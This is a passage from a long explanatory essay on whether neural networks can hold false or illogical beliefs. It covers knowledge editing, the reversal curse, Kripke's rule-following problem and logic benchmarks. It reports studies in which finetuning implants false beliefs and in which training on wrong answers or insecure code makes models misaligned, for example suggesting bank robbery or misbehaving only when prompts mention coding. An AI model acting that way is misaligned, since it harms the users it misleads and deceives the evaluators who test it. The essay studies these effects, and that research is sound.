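Edits to facts about well-known subjects were especially unlikely to spread to related facts. With one editing method, GPT-J drew the logical consequences of an edit 53.8% of the time for randomly chosen facts, but only 5.5% of the time for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because more facts depend on the popular ones. If they are right, edits to small sums should be even less likely to spread, since few facts have as many consequences as 2 + 2 = 4.

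### Facts learned in one direction

The clearest failure involves a very simple inference, from "A is B" to "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model could then give the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For facts taught with the name first, the model, when given the description, assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

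The models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so they were capable of the logical step. A simple explanation for the failure is the training objective. Training on the sentence about Hawthorne raises the probability of the name after the description, but nothing in the sentence trains the model to produce the description after the name. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on facts in one direction leaves the weights needed for the other direction at zero.

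*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that some reversals are invalid. "Canberra is a city" does not mean that any given city is Canberra. Berglund and colleagues used descriptions that each fitted only one person, so their reversals were valid.

A false belief may not spread to related answers. A model trained on "7 × 8 = 54" might give 54 for the product and still answer 56 when asked which number divided by 8 gives 7. The new belief would then conflict with an old one, but the conflict would not show unless a question involved both.

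### Training for consistency

The basic failure has persisted in newer models, although most of the tests use fairly small ones. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that Gemma-3 4B still scored close to 0% on reversals after ordinary training. Editing has improved more on some tests than on others. *SUIT* (2025) compared three methods on 100 edits to popular subjects. With the two newer methods, the edit always held when the subject was called by another name, but the model drew the edit's logical consequences only 21% and 26% of the time. None of the three methods succeeded when the question described the edited subject indirectly, such as by asking about the siblings of the founder of Prince's record label. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to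 right. It reports scores of 33% and 50% for logical consequences, but these come from only nine and eight edits.

The most successful remedy is to work out the consequences first and put them in the training data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the test with invented celebrities on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model's accuracy on reversals was close to zero after fine-tuning, but almost perfect when the same documents were in its prompt. The researchers then had a model write down what followed from the documents, and added these inferences to the training data. A model fine-tuned on the larger set did about as well as one with the documents in its prompt.

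They also trained the model on syllogisms made of nonsense words, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model should conclude that all troff are yomp. The fine-tuned model did somewhat better than guessing, perhaps because it associated words that appeared near each other. But association would link the words just as well if the premises began with "some", and then the conclusion wouldn't follow. Even if some students are musicians and some musicians are retired, there may be no retired students. A model that spreads its beliefs by association will therefore draw some invalid conclusions along with the valid ones.

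Working out a claim's consequences in advance helps the claim spread. This may explain why synthetic document finetuning, which trains on documents that spell out those consequences, spreads false claims further than editing does. Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained on a false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But the spread has limits. Training on the claim that mathematics depends on location raised a probe's score for the claim itself much more than its scores for related statements.

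Another approach changes the training objective. Coda-Forno and colleagues gave Gemma each fact with some words hidden, followed by the complete sentence, so that it sometimes had to work out the earlier name from the later one. Its accuracy on reversed facts about celebrities rose to 45%. When the researchers never hid the earlier name, accuracy was 0%.

They also examined the models' internal activity to see whether a fact and its reverse had become one piece of knowledge. The activity for the two remained far apart, and a probe could not distinguish the step from a fact to its own reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. The model seems to have stored two separate entries that happened to be consistent. This evidence covers only simple, linear patterns, so a more complicated link might exist. But if there are two entries, correcting a false belief in one direction could leave it in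 place in the other.

A more ambitious method would train a network to detect contradictions in general and revise its beliefs to remove them. *VAL-Bench* (2025) explains that researchers can't yet do this directly, because they have no way to measure whether one internal representation contradicts or follows from another. They can instead check whether the network's answers contradict each other. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) describes a program that asks a model about a statement and its negation, then makes the two answers consistent. This improved the performance of both models tested, without further training.

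A perfectly consistent model could still have false beliefs, just as a theorem prover with a false axiom can consistently derive false theorems. If a model accepts 7 × 8 = 54 and also adds correctly, it can become consistent by giving up either the false product or correct addition. It would probably keep addition, because far more of its other answers depend on it. But a small network trained only on sums that are one too high is already consistent, so comparing its answers with one another might never reveal the error.

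### Wrong answers that change a model's conduct

So far, networks trained on false claims have accepted fewer of the claims' consequences than logical consistency would require. Training on wrong answers can also change a network's behavior in ways that don't follow logically from those answers. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this "emergent misalignment". Misalignment is behavior that conflicts with what developers and users want.

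*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether wrong answers in eight other fields would do the same: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each field, a language model wrote 6,000 questions a user might ask, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked them 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

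Models became misaligned when trained on wrong answers but not when trained on correct ones. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The researchers report that wrong answers in all eight fields, including mathematics, caused a similar degree of misalignment, and more than the insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly greater effect than absurd ones.

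A wrong answer in mathematics does not logically imply that people should rob banks, so the researchers looked for a connection inside the models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they linked to toxic characters in text, became more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The training seems to have taught the models to answer as the kind of character who would mislead a user about algebra and might also recommend a crime.

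This makes the result weak evidence that false mathematical beliefs spread. The tests measured conduct, and a model that imitates a malicious tutor may still be able to give the right answers. It also helps explain why other training on mathematical errors need not have the same effect. For example, when Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen for its own common mistakes, the rewarded solutions were mostly real attempts at the problem. But they tested mathematics, not conduct, so their models may have changed in ways they didn't look for.

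Later work has found the effect in other models, including Qwen3.5 trained on insecure code (*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, 2026). The effect is usually partial. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of unrelated prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varied a lot between questions, and that they could partly predict which questions would be affected from a model's internal activity before the training.

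How far misalignment spreads depends more on the kind of task than on the field. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), models trained to be bad tutors in one subject tended to be bad tutors in others, while misalignment spread less evenly between tasks. Summarising a passage of mathematics also gives a model less opportunity to be harmful than answering a question about a risky investment, because a bad summary is usually just incoherent.

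### What decides how far an error spreads

The single adding unit from earlier shows how an error can spread without any reasoning. Suppose that a developer trains a perfect adder on 2 + 2 → 5 and nothing else. Each correction raises both weights twice as much as the constant, so training stops when the weights have each risen by 2/9 and the constant by 1/9, because 2 × 2/9 + 2 × 2/9 + 1/9 = 1. The answer to any other sum has then risen by:

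(2a + 2b + 1)/9

The unit now gives about 8.7 for 3 + 4 and about 428 for 100 + 250. In the network with a separate threshold unit for every sum, changing the answer to 2 + 2 to 5 affected no other answer. The two networks gave the same answers to all single-digit sums before the change, but only the first uses the same weights for every sum.

The top of the fraction measures how far training on 2 + 2 and training on a + b push the weights in the same direction. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) tests whether a measure of this kind, called gradient similarity, predicts which consequences of an edit a language model will pick up. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes ripple effects mainly to correlations between a model's internal representations. This would explain why changes reach some unrelated claims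 and miss some logical consequences. A logical connection carries a change from one claim to another only to the extent that training has led the model to handle both claims with the same weights.

A large language model probably contains both arrangements. Llama, for example, adds months and plain numbers with the same few units, so training that altered those units could cause errors in both. A model might instead store "2 + 2 = 5" as an isolated exception, as small networks did with false answers on the 97-hour clock. Training on varied examples that all follow one false rule is more likely to change the shared weights than repeating a single sentence, which is easy to store as an exception.

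The rest of the training data can limit how far an error spreads. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that misalignment depended on the proportion of wrong answers in the training data, and that 200 good examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Researchers can also add a penalty for changing a model's answers on other subjects, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

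These measures may only hide the change. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. The models seemed well behaved in standard tests but gave misaligned answers when their instructions mentioned coding, and more often when the mixture had contained more insecure code. The effects of a false sum could likewise appear only with certain prompts, much as the quirky models added wrongly only when a particular name appeared in the prompt.

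## Is a network trained on wrong sums mistaken, or following a different rule?

A network that gets every sum wrong in the same way may be following a different rule correctly. The single adding unit that gave 5 for 2 + 2 computes a + b + 1 correctly for every pair of numbers in its range. If its answers are about that function, they are all true, and the network has no false beliefs.

The answers can also be true if "+" keeps its usual meaning but the numerals change theirs. Suppose someone counted apples by saying "zero, one, two" and took the last word as the number of apples. This person would call three apples "2" and six apples "5", so "2 + 2 = 5" would mean that three and three make six. All the unit's answers are true on this reading. For example, the unit gives 351 for 100 + 250, which would mean that 101 and 251 make 352.

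We could therefore say that the unit adds wrongly, that it correctly computes a + b + 1, or that it adds correctly using numerals that each stand for a number one higher than usual. Its answers fit all three descriptions equally well.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised the same kind of problem about people in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic says that you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant "quus":

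x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All your past sums used numbers below 57, so your answers fit quus as well as plus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic is asking what fact about you makes it true that you meant addition. He doesn't deny that 68 and 57 add up to 125.

You might reply that you learned a general method. To add 68 and 57, you count out 68 marbles and 57 marbles, push them together and count the whole heap. The sceptic answers that by "count" you may have meant "quount", which gives the same result as counting unless the heap was made by combining two others, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case, quounting gives 5. The sceptic can reinterpret any further rule you use to explain "count" in the same way.

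The problem remains if we talk about a network's beliefs instead of its symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* applies it to both, since we can also ask what makes a belief about 68 and 57 a belief about their sum.

Trained networks often learn something that, like quus, agrees with addition only up to a point, although nobody seriously thinks that people mean quus. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, treat a model's training examples as the past sums in Kripke's story. The models in their addition experiment were nearly perfect on numbers as long as those in their training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. People also make more slips in longer sums, but Barman and colleagues would expect that decline to be gradual. They tried six remedies from earlier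 research, many of which let the models add longer numbers, but accuracy still eventually collapsed.

### Do dispositions settle the rule?

A common reply to the sceptic is that what you mean depends on what you are disposed to do, including in cases that never come up. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Similarly, you meant plus if you would have answered 125 to 68 + 57, and quus if you would have answered 5. This reply seems even stronger for a network than for a person, because researchers can give the network 68 and 57 and check its answer.

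Kripke objected that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you aren't disposed to add them. Your dispositions therefore fit both addition and "skaddition", which gives the sum for numbers you could manage and 5 for all others. The adding unit has limits too. In a 16-bit format that cannot store 2,049, it gives 2,048 for 2,048 + 0, so its output matches a + b + 1 only for smaller numbers.

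A defender of dispositions can appeal to what a person would say under ideal conditions, such as with unlimited memory. Kripke thought that nobody knows what a person would say with enough extra brain matter to hold numbers now too large for them. The person might go mad. We could stipulate that the person would do what they intended, but the sceptic was asking what they intended.

This objection is weaker for the adding unit, because we can run the same weights on a computer that stores more digits, and the unit will then give a + b + 1 for larger numbers. The objection is stronger for a language model. More memory lets the model read longer sums than those in its training data, but its answers may be wrong, as in the experiments on longer numbers. Such answers don't show that the model was an ideal adder limited only by memory.

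Kripke's objection about error matters more here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker who always answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We would normally say that she means addition and keeps getting it wrong. But if her dispositions determine what she means, she doesn't mean addition, and her answers correctly follow a different rule. On this theory, nobody could make the same mistake every time. The theory gives the adding unit a definite rule, but only by assuming from the start that the unit can't be mistaken.

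Kripke's underlying complaint was that a disposition is a fact about what someone will say, while a rule determines what they ought to say. One response, proposed in *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism*, is to drop the "ought" and explain meaning without any criteria of correctness. Meaning would instead depend on how far speakers' dispositions agree or, for an isolated speaker, on how stable they are. A network's dispositions are perfectly stable once training has stopped, so on this view its symbols could have a meaning. But its answers would be neither right nor wrong, so we could not call it mistaken.

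### What inspecting the weights would settle

Researchers can examine a network's weights more closely than anyone can examine a brain, and this answers some of the sceptic's questions. A network that computed quus would need some part that detects numbers of 57 or more and replaces the sum with 5. If researchers had worked out the whole mechanism, as they nearly did for the small network that adds by rotating around a circle, they could see whether it had such a part without testing it on 68 + 57.

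The adding unit's weights show that it will output a + b + 1 even for untested pairs of numbers, up to the limits of the hardware, but they don't show whether the extra 1 is a mistake. That depends on what the inputs and outputs stand for, which can differ while the weights stay the same. If "+" means addition and the numerals have their usual meanings, the 1 is an error. If each numeral stands for one more than usual, the 1 makes the answers correct. The inputs a and b then stand for a + 1 and b + 1, which add up to a + b + 2, and the numeral for that number is a + b + 1.

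### The case that illogical belief is impossible

If we can always reinterpret a network's symbols so that its answers are true, perhaps nothing can hold a thoroughly illogical belief. Philosophers discussed this possibility long before neural networks existed.

In the preface to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), the German logician Gottlob Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours. He was arguing against the view that logic merely describes how people think. On that view, our laws would hold for us and theirs for them. Frege said the beings would have "a hitherto unknown kind of madness". He thought the laws of logic prescribe how anyone should think, so these beings would be wrong.

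It is less clear whether Frege believed beings with different laws of logic would be thinking at all. He mentions the opinion that someone who rejected a basic law, such as that everything is identical to itself, would eventually have to "abandon judgement altogether", but says he neither disputes nor endorses it. Chess may illustrate the opinion. Someone who moves a knight to the wrong square by accident is still playing chess, but someone who recognises no rules for moving knights is not. *The Reasoning of Other Cultures and Past Cultures* (Broadview Press, 2011) supposes that the beings' strange laws would include arithmetic as well as logic, and asks whether what Frege describes is possible.

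The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought that apparent cases of illogical belief are usually the interpreter's fault. *Analyticity, Undeniability, and Truth* (1992) sums up his position as "an illogical culture is a mistranslated one". If a translator decides that a word in an unfamiliar language means "and", then finds that its speakers accept "P and Q" while rejecting P, the translator should conclude that the word doesn't mean "and". In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), Quine argued that someone who tries to deny a law of logic likewise only changes the subject.

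We can try reinterpreting the threshold unit that concluded it had rained because the street was wet. If we translate its "if P then Q" as "if Q then P", the unit is performing modus ponens. Suppose that a larger network also makes the ordinary inference from rain to a wet street. We could then translate its "if" as "if and only if", which makes both inferences valid. But suppose it also accepts that burst water mains sometimes wet the street on dry days. Its translated premise, that the street is wet if and only if it has rained, would then be false. The translation removes the bad inference but leaves the network with a false premise. Reinterpretation also becomes harder as the network produces more statements to account for.

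Quine also held that we could in principle revise any belief, even a law of logic. Bryant notes in *Resolving Quine's Conflict* that many philosophers have found this hard to reconcile with his views on translation. Quine answered in 1981 that we might give up a law without accepting anything contrary to it. If so, a network could stop accepting a law of logic, but we could never correctly interpret it as accepting the law's denial.

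Donald Davidson based a general theory on this kind of interpretation. His principle of charity says that we can work out what people mean only by assuming that most of what they believe is true. If a friend says the shop is shut and we can see that it is open, we can call this a mistake because we already agree about what shops are and what it means for one to be shut. If we disagreed about those things too, we would have no reason to think the friend was talking about a shop. Dennett's interpreter starts from a similar assumption about a system's rationality.

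On Davidson's principle, the less a system agrees with us, the less we can say that it is wrong. The network built from a hundred threshold units looks mistaken about 2 + 2 because its other 99 sums are correct. The adding unit agrees with us on no sums, so we should reinterpret it instead of calling it mistaken.

*Analyticity, Undeniability, and Truth* points out that a law of logic might be impossible to deny and still not be true. The arguments about translation, if they work, only restrict which beliefs we can attribute to others, so Frege's claim that the laws bind everyone needs a separate defence.

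### People who deny obvious truths

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that people can fully understand a logical truth and still reject it. One of his examples is "Every vixen is a vixen". He describes a man called Peter, who thinks this sentence implies that at least one vixen exists. Peter also believes a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes, so he denies the sentence. Another man, Stephen, thinks that because "vixen" is a vague word, it is neither true nor false that some borderline animals are vixens, and that this keeps the whole sentence from being true.

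Both men have strange opinions, but they seem to understand English. They can use "every" and "vixen" in ordinary conversation, and they reject the sentence because of theories they can explain.

Quine could say that Peter's "every vixen" means "there are vixens, and every one of them". Peter's denial would then follow from his false belief about foxes, and he would have made no error of logic. But Peter thinks he is describing the word that everyone uses, and that other people are wrong about it. Translating him Quine's way would erase a disagreement that he and his opponents both insist is real. This objection seems to me the stronger side of the argument, but the example works only because Peter already shares so much of the language.

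The philosopher Graham Priest believes that some contradictions are true. He and Richard Routley coined the word "dialetheism" for this view in 1981, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One motivation for it is the sentence "This sentence is false". If the sentence is true, then what it states is correct, so it is false. If it is false, then what it states is still correct, so it is true. Priest accepts that it is both true and false.

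He doesn't accept every contradiction, and he uses a logic in which contradictions don't imply everything. In the earlier proof that the Moon is made of cheese, he would reject the last step, which goes from "P or Q" and "not P" to Q. If P is both true and false, both premises can be true even though Q is not.

Priest can explain the standard view and give reasons for rejecting it, which makes it less likely that he has misunderstood the word "contradiction". Flanagan (2013) quotes a remark that misunderstanding might be a natural guess if you overheard him in a pub, but a less attractive one once you talked to him. If Priest and his critics mean the same thing by "not", at least one side is sincerely and thoughtfully wrong about logic. Quine would have to say that they are talking past each other, which is hard to believe of people who have studied one another's arguments for decades.

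### A small network that has seen only false sums

None of this helps much with the adding unit, because Peter and Priest share a language with the people who disagree with them, and the unit doesn't. It receives only two numbers, without a plus sign. Its developer decides to print "+" between them on a screen.

A false output isn't enough to show that a network has false beliefs. If the screen shows "2 + 2 = 5" to a customer, the sentence is false given the public meaning of the symbols, and the customer may lose money by relying on it. The same can be true of a misprinted multiplication table, and nobody thinks the table has false beliefs.

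We could instead judge the unit by what its developer built it for, but that would show only whether it is useful to someone, not whether it has a false belief. A calculator that gives 5 for 2 + 2 is faulty because people make calculators to add. But if a shop uses the same unit, with the same weights, to work out the price of two items and a one-dollar bag, 5 is the correct answer for two items at two dollars each. Even if two people train identical units on the same false sums, the result is a failure for the one who wanted an adder and had a bad list of examples, and a success for the one who wanted to study false sums.

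The unit's sums also can't conflict with anything else it does, because it only produces sums, and they all fit one rule. Suppose researchers trained a larger network to do the same sums and also count dots in pictures, using the same numerals. If it answered 5 for a picture of five dots, we could rule out that it starts counting from zero. Its "+" might still mean a + b + 1. To rule that out, the network would have to use "+" for combining groups, for example by writing "2 + 2" when two dots joined two others. If it then gave 5 for the sum and 4 for the combined picture, it would have two answers to the same question.

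Until a network has abilities like these, calling it mistaken about arithmetic describes what we wanted from it more than what it believes. The models trained on a mixture of right and wrong algebra are a less clear case, because their training text used the same symbols for both rules.

### A language model that counts four apples

A hypothetical language model says 2 + 2 = 5 but correctly counts four apples when a user lists them. It learned "+" from text by people who use the sign for addition, and the users it answers use the sign the same way. Kripke thought we can say someone means addition if enough of that person's answers agree with ours. This model would easily meet that standard, since it gets nearly all its other sums right.

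According to Barman and colleagues, other people keep correcting a speaker, whereas a model in a test is checked against a fixed list of past judgements. This difference is smaller for a chatbot because users can object to its answers, although their objections usually don't change its weights.

The model's other answers also suggest that it means addition. It answers 3 + 1 with 4, describes adding as putting groups together, and uses "+" correctly in programs. A sceptic could still claim that its "+" stands for a function that matches addition except when both inputs are 2. To test this, a user could put two apples next to two others, have the model count them, and ask whether the count conflicts with 2 + 2 = 5. If its "+" stood for that other function, the model could consistently accept both the count of four and 2 + 2 = 5. If it withdrew the sum because of the count, that would be evidence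 that it had meant addition and made a mistake.

The model might also withdraw the sum just because the user seemed unhappy with it. To check for this, the user could also object to a correct sum, perhaps by claiming to have put three apples with three others and counted seven. If the model then abandoned 3 + 3 = 6, it would only be deferring to the user.

The sceptic could always reply that the model quounts its apples rather than counts them. But the sceptic could say the same of the person asking the questions, so this reply gives us no special reason to doubt what the model means.

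The correct count helps to show that the model means addition, but it is also evidence that the model doesn't believe 2 + 2 = 5, because the model doesn't rely on the wrong sum when it counts.

A model that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would also rely on that sum in other tasks, and it would agree that counting four apples in two pairs conflicted with its belief. It might even keep the belief and conclude that it had missed an apple.

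## How far can learned reasoning be trusted on matters of logic?

The model that counts four apples and insists on five is hypothetical, and in most of the experiments so far, researchers deliberately tried to give a network false beliefs. Nobody has deliberately misled the models that most people use. Running on hardware that computes exactly doesn't make those models logical, so whether they reason correctly depends on what they learned from ordinary training. Early models did poorly on tests of this, but newer ones do well on some of those tests. The best models now produce research mathematics, although some of it contains mistakes as simple as a wrong sign.

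### Right answers without the right rule

A network can score almost perfectly on logic problems without having learned logic. Zhang, Li and colleagues showed this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), using BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Each problem gave some facts, such as "Alice is smart", and some rules, such as "If Alice is smart and cautious, she is sad". The network had to decide whether another fact followed, which took at most six steps of reasoning.

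The researchers first proved that BERT was capable of this by setting its weights by hand so that each layer applied the rules once and passed on any new facts. This version solved every problem. They then trained ordinary copies of BERT on random problems generated by two programs. One program chose the facts and rules first and worked out what followed from them, while the other chose the conclusions first and wrote facts and rules to fit. Both could produce any problem of this kind, but some problems were more likely to come from one program than the other. Each program supplied 560,000 problems for training and testing.

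| Training problems | Test problems | No steps | Two steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules chosen first | Rules chosen first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 95.5% |
| Rules chosen first | Conclusions chosen first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 57.3% |
| Conclusions chosen first | Conclusions chosen first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Conclusions chosen first | Rules chosen first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 69.2% |

Guessing between two answers would be right about 50% of the time. The same conclusions follow from a set of facts and rules however it was generated, so the trained networks can't have been applying the rules as the hand-built one did.

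The networks could have been using clues such as the number of rules. An extra rule never makes a provable fact unprovable, so "yes" tends to be the right answer when a problem has many rules. In the set where the program chose the rules first, "yes" was clearly the likelier answer once there were more than 40. Zhang and colleagues could remove this clue by balancing the data, but they argue that there are countless others, because such patterns come from logic itself. Training on both sets together didn't solve the problem either. The accuracy of a network trained this way fell to 55.2% on six-step problems when the researchers slightly changed the second program.

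This network learned a bad way of drawing conclusions from training answers that were all true. The inference "There are many rules, so the answer is yes" is invalid, but it gives the right answer most of the time.

BERT had to reach its answer in one pass through its layers, whereas current models can write out their steps. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that even without writing anything, the best models can reliably follow a chain of five or six links. With written reasoning, some can handle much more complicated structures. In one example from *Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem* (2025), models had to reconstruct which statements in a formal proof followed from which. GPT-5 found all 18 links, Claude Opus 4.1 invented two, and DeepSeek V3.1 gave only correct links but missed many. A single proof is weak evidence of how often each model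 would succeed.

Clues of this kind can still distort the tests. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tests seven models on whether they can tell if a set of conditions can all be true together. A model can score deceptively well by answering "yes" too often, so a model that answers "yes" must also state which claims would be true and which false. A program can then check whether those values meet all the conditions.

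### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Ordinary text contains another tempting clue, which is whether the conclusion sounds true. Consider this argument:

- All students read.
- Some people who read are professors.
- Therefore some students are professors.

Most people see that "All students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors" is an invalid argument. But if "are professors" becomes "write essays", many people accept the argument, although its form is the same. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) cites an early experiment in which people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new arguments of this kind and gave them to people, GPT-3.5 and several Google models. Both the people and the models tended to call an argument valid if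 its conclusion was believable.

They also used a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the D, which might not have a 3 behind it, and the 7, which might have a D behind it. People often choose the 3 instead of the 7, as if the rule also meant that every 3 has a D behind it. Like affirming the consequent, this confuses "if P then Q" with "if Q then P". People do better with a realistic rule, such as that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and so did most of the models. Human performance is not a high standard here, since even academic mathematicians scored below 50% on the abstract version in earlier research.

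Some newer models have almost lost the bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. In one, the premises are that everything with an engine needs oil and that cars need oil, and the conclusion is that cars have engines. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, an error called affirming the consequent. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 100% of the arguments correctly when their validity matched the believability of their conclusions, and 98.6% when the two conflicted. Llama 3.3 70B, the model in which Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims, scored 85.3% and 53.6%. The average gap across all 14 models was 10.8 percentage points.

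Believability doesn't account for all of that gap. Half of the arguments used nonsense words, and the researchers grouped conclusions about "blargs" and "zimons" with the unbelievable ones. A model that was only less accurate when reasoning with nonsense words would therefore have shown some of the same gap.

Researchers still considered the problem serious enough in 2026 to hold a contest on it. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring formula:

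score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The content effect measures how much believability affects a system's verdicts. A system's score is its accuracy, reduced if it shows a content effect.

A model that accepts the argument about cars may not believe that affirming the consequent is valid. The same test includes the argument that all insects need oxygen and mice need oxygen, so mice are insects. If the model rejects this argument, it has no stable disposition to use the rule. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites earlier work which found that language models learn content-independent ways of reasoning, but that these are entangled with their world knowledge. This would explain why a model can reason correctly about nonsense words and then make a mistake about cars.

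Such a bias does little harm when someone only wants to know whether cars have engines, but it matters more when they want a model to find the weak point in an argument whose conclusion they already believe and the model also treats as true.

### Unfamiliar bases and small kiwis

Another way to test whether a model has learned a general method is to change the conditions of a familiar task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) does this with addition in base nine, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 36 and 47, one first adds 6 and 7, which make nine plus four, so one writes 4 and carries 1. The next column is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 84.

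GPT-4 answered all 1,000 two-digit sums correctly in base ten but only 23.4% of them in base nine. When asked to think step by step, it scored 98.2% in base ten and 38.6% in base nine. It usually interpreted base nine correctly, giving the right next number 90% of the time. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. This suggests that it relied on the kinds of sums that were most common in its training data. But it wasn't only repeating memorized sums, because 16 worked examples raised its score in base nine to 88.4%.

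Wu and colleagues accept that people would also do worse in base nine, but expect that they would get the sums right given enough time. Models that write out their reasoning have something like this extra time. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, solved every number puzzle in one experiment, whatever base the puzzle used.

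*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) includes a small reasoning model's response to 66 + 50 in base seven. The model converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base ten, adds them to get 83, and converts the result back to base seven, giving 146. It still relies on its habit of adding in base ten, but the method is valid, and many people would do the same.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 school math problems from a popular test and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Gemma2-9B-it's score fell from 87.0% on the originals to 79.1% on the new versions, while GPT-4o's fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. Other researchers argued that many of the differences weren't statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues agree that this follows from their critics' assumptions but reject those assumptions. They think someone who truly understood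 a problem would solve every version of it.

Adding a clause that didn't affect the answer lowered scores much further. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. With clauses like this, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and that of o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. Giving models eight worked examples of the same problem without the extra clause didn't generally fix this.

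Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models imitated solutions from their training data and weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning. The kiwi error is weak evidence for such a strong claim. School problems rarely mention a number for no reason, so a model might guess that small kiwis aren't supposed to count. That would be a misreading of the question, but the calculation that followed was correct. Another error is harder to explain as a misreading. The problem gave today's prices, mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year and asked what someone should pay now. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

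*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) uses a better method to find out what goes wrong, comparing each irrelevant clause with a filler clause that contains the same number but doesn't suggest any calculation. If a model fails only on the first, the problem is how it interprets the clause. Lengthening the problems with harmless text lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, so extra length explains very little. The kiwi scores come from 2024 models and are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

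### Research mathematics with sign errors

Models have since become much better at harder mathematics. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Olympiad problems have known answers, but the newest results concern open research questions, so they are harder and slower to check.

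On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had expanded its evaluations because scores on its existing mathematics tests could hardly rise further, and had given the model about 4,000 problems. On average, each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

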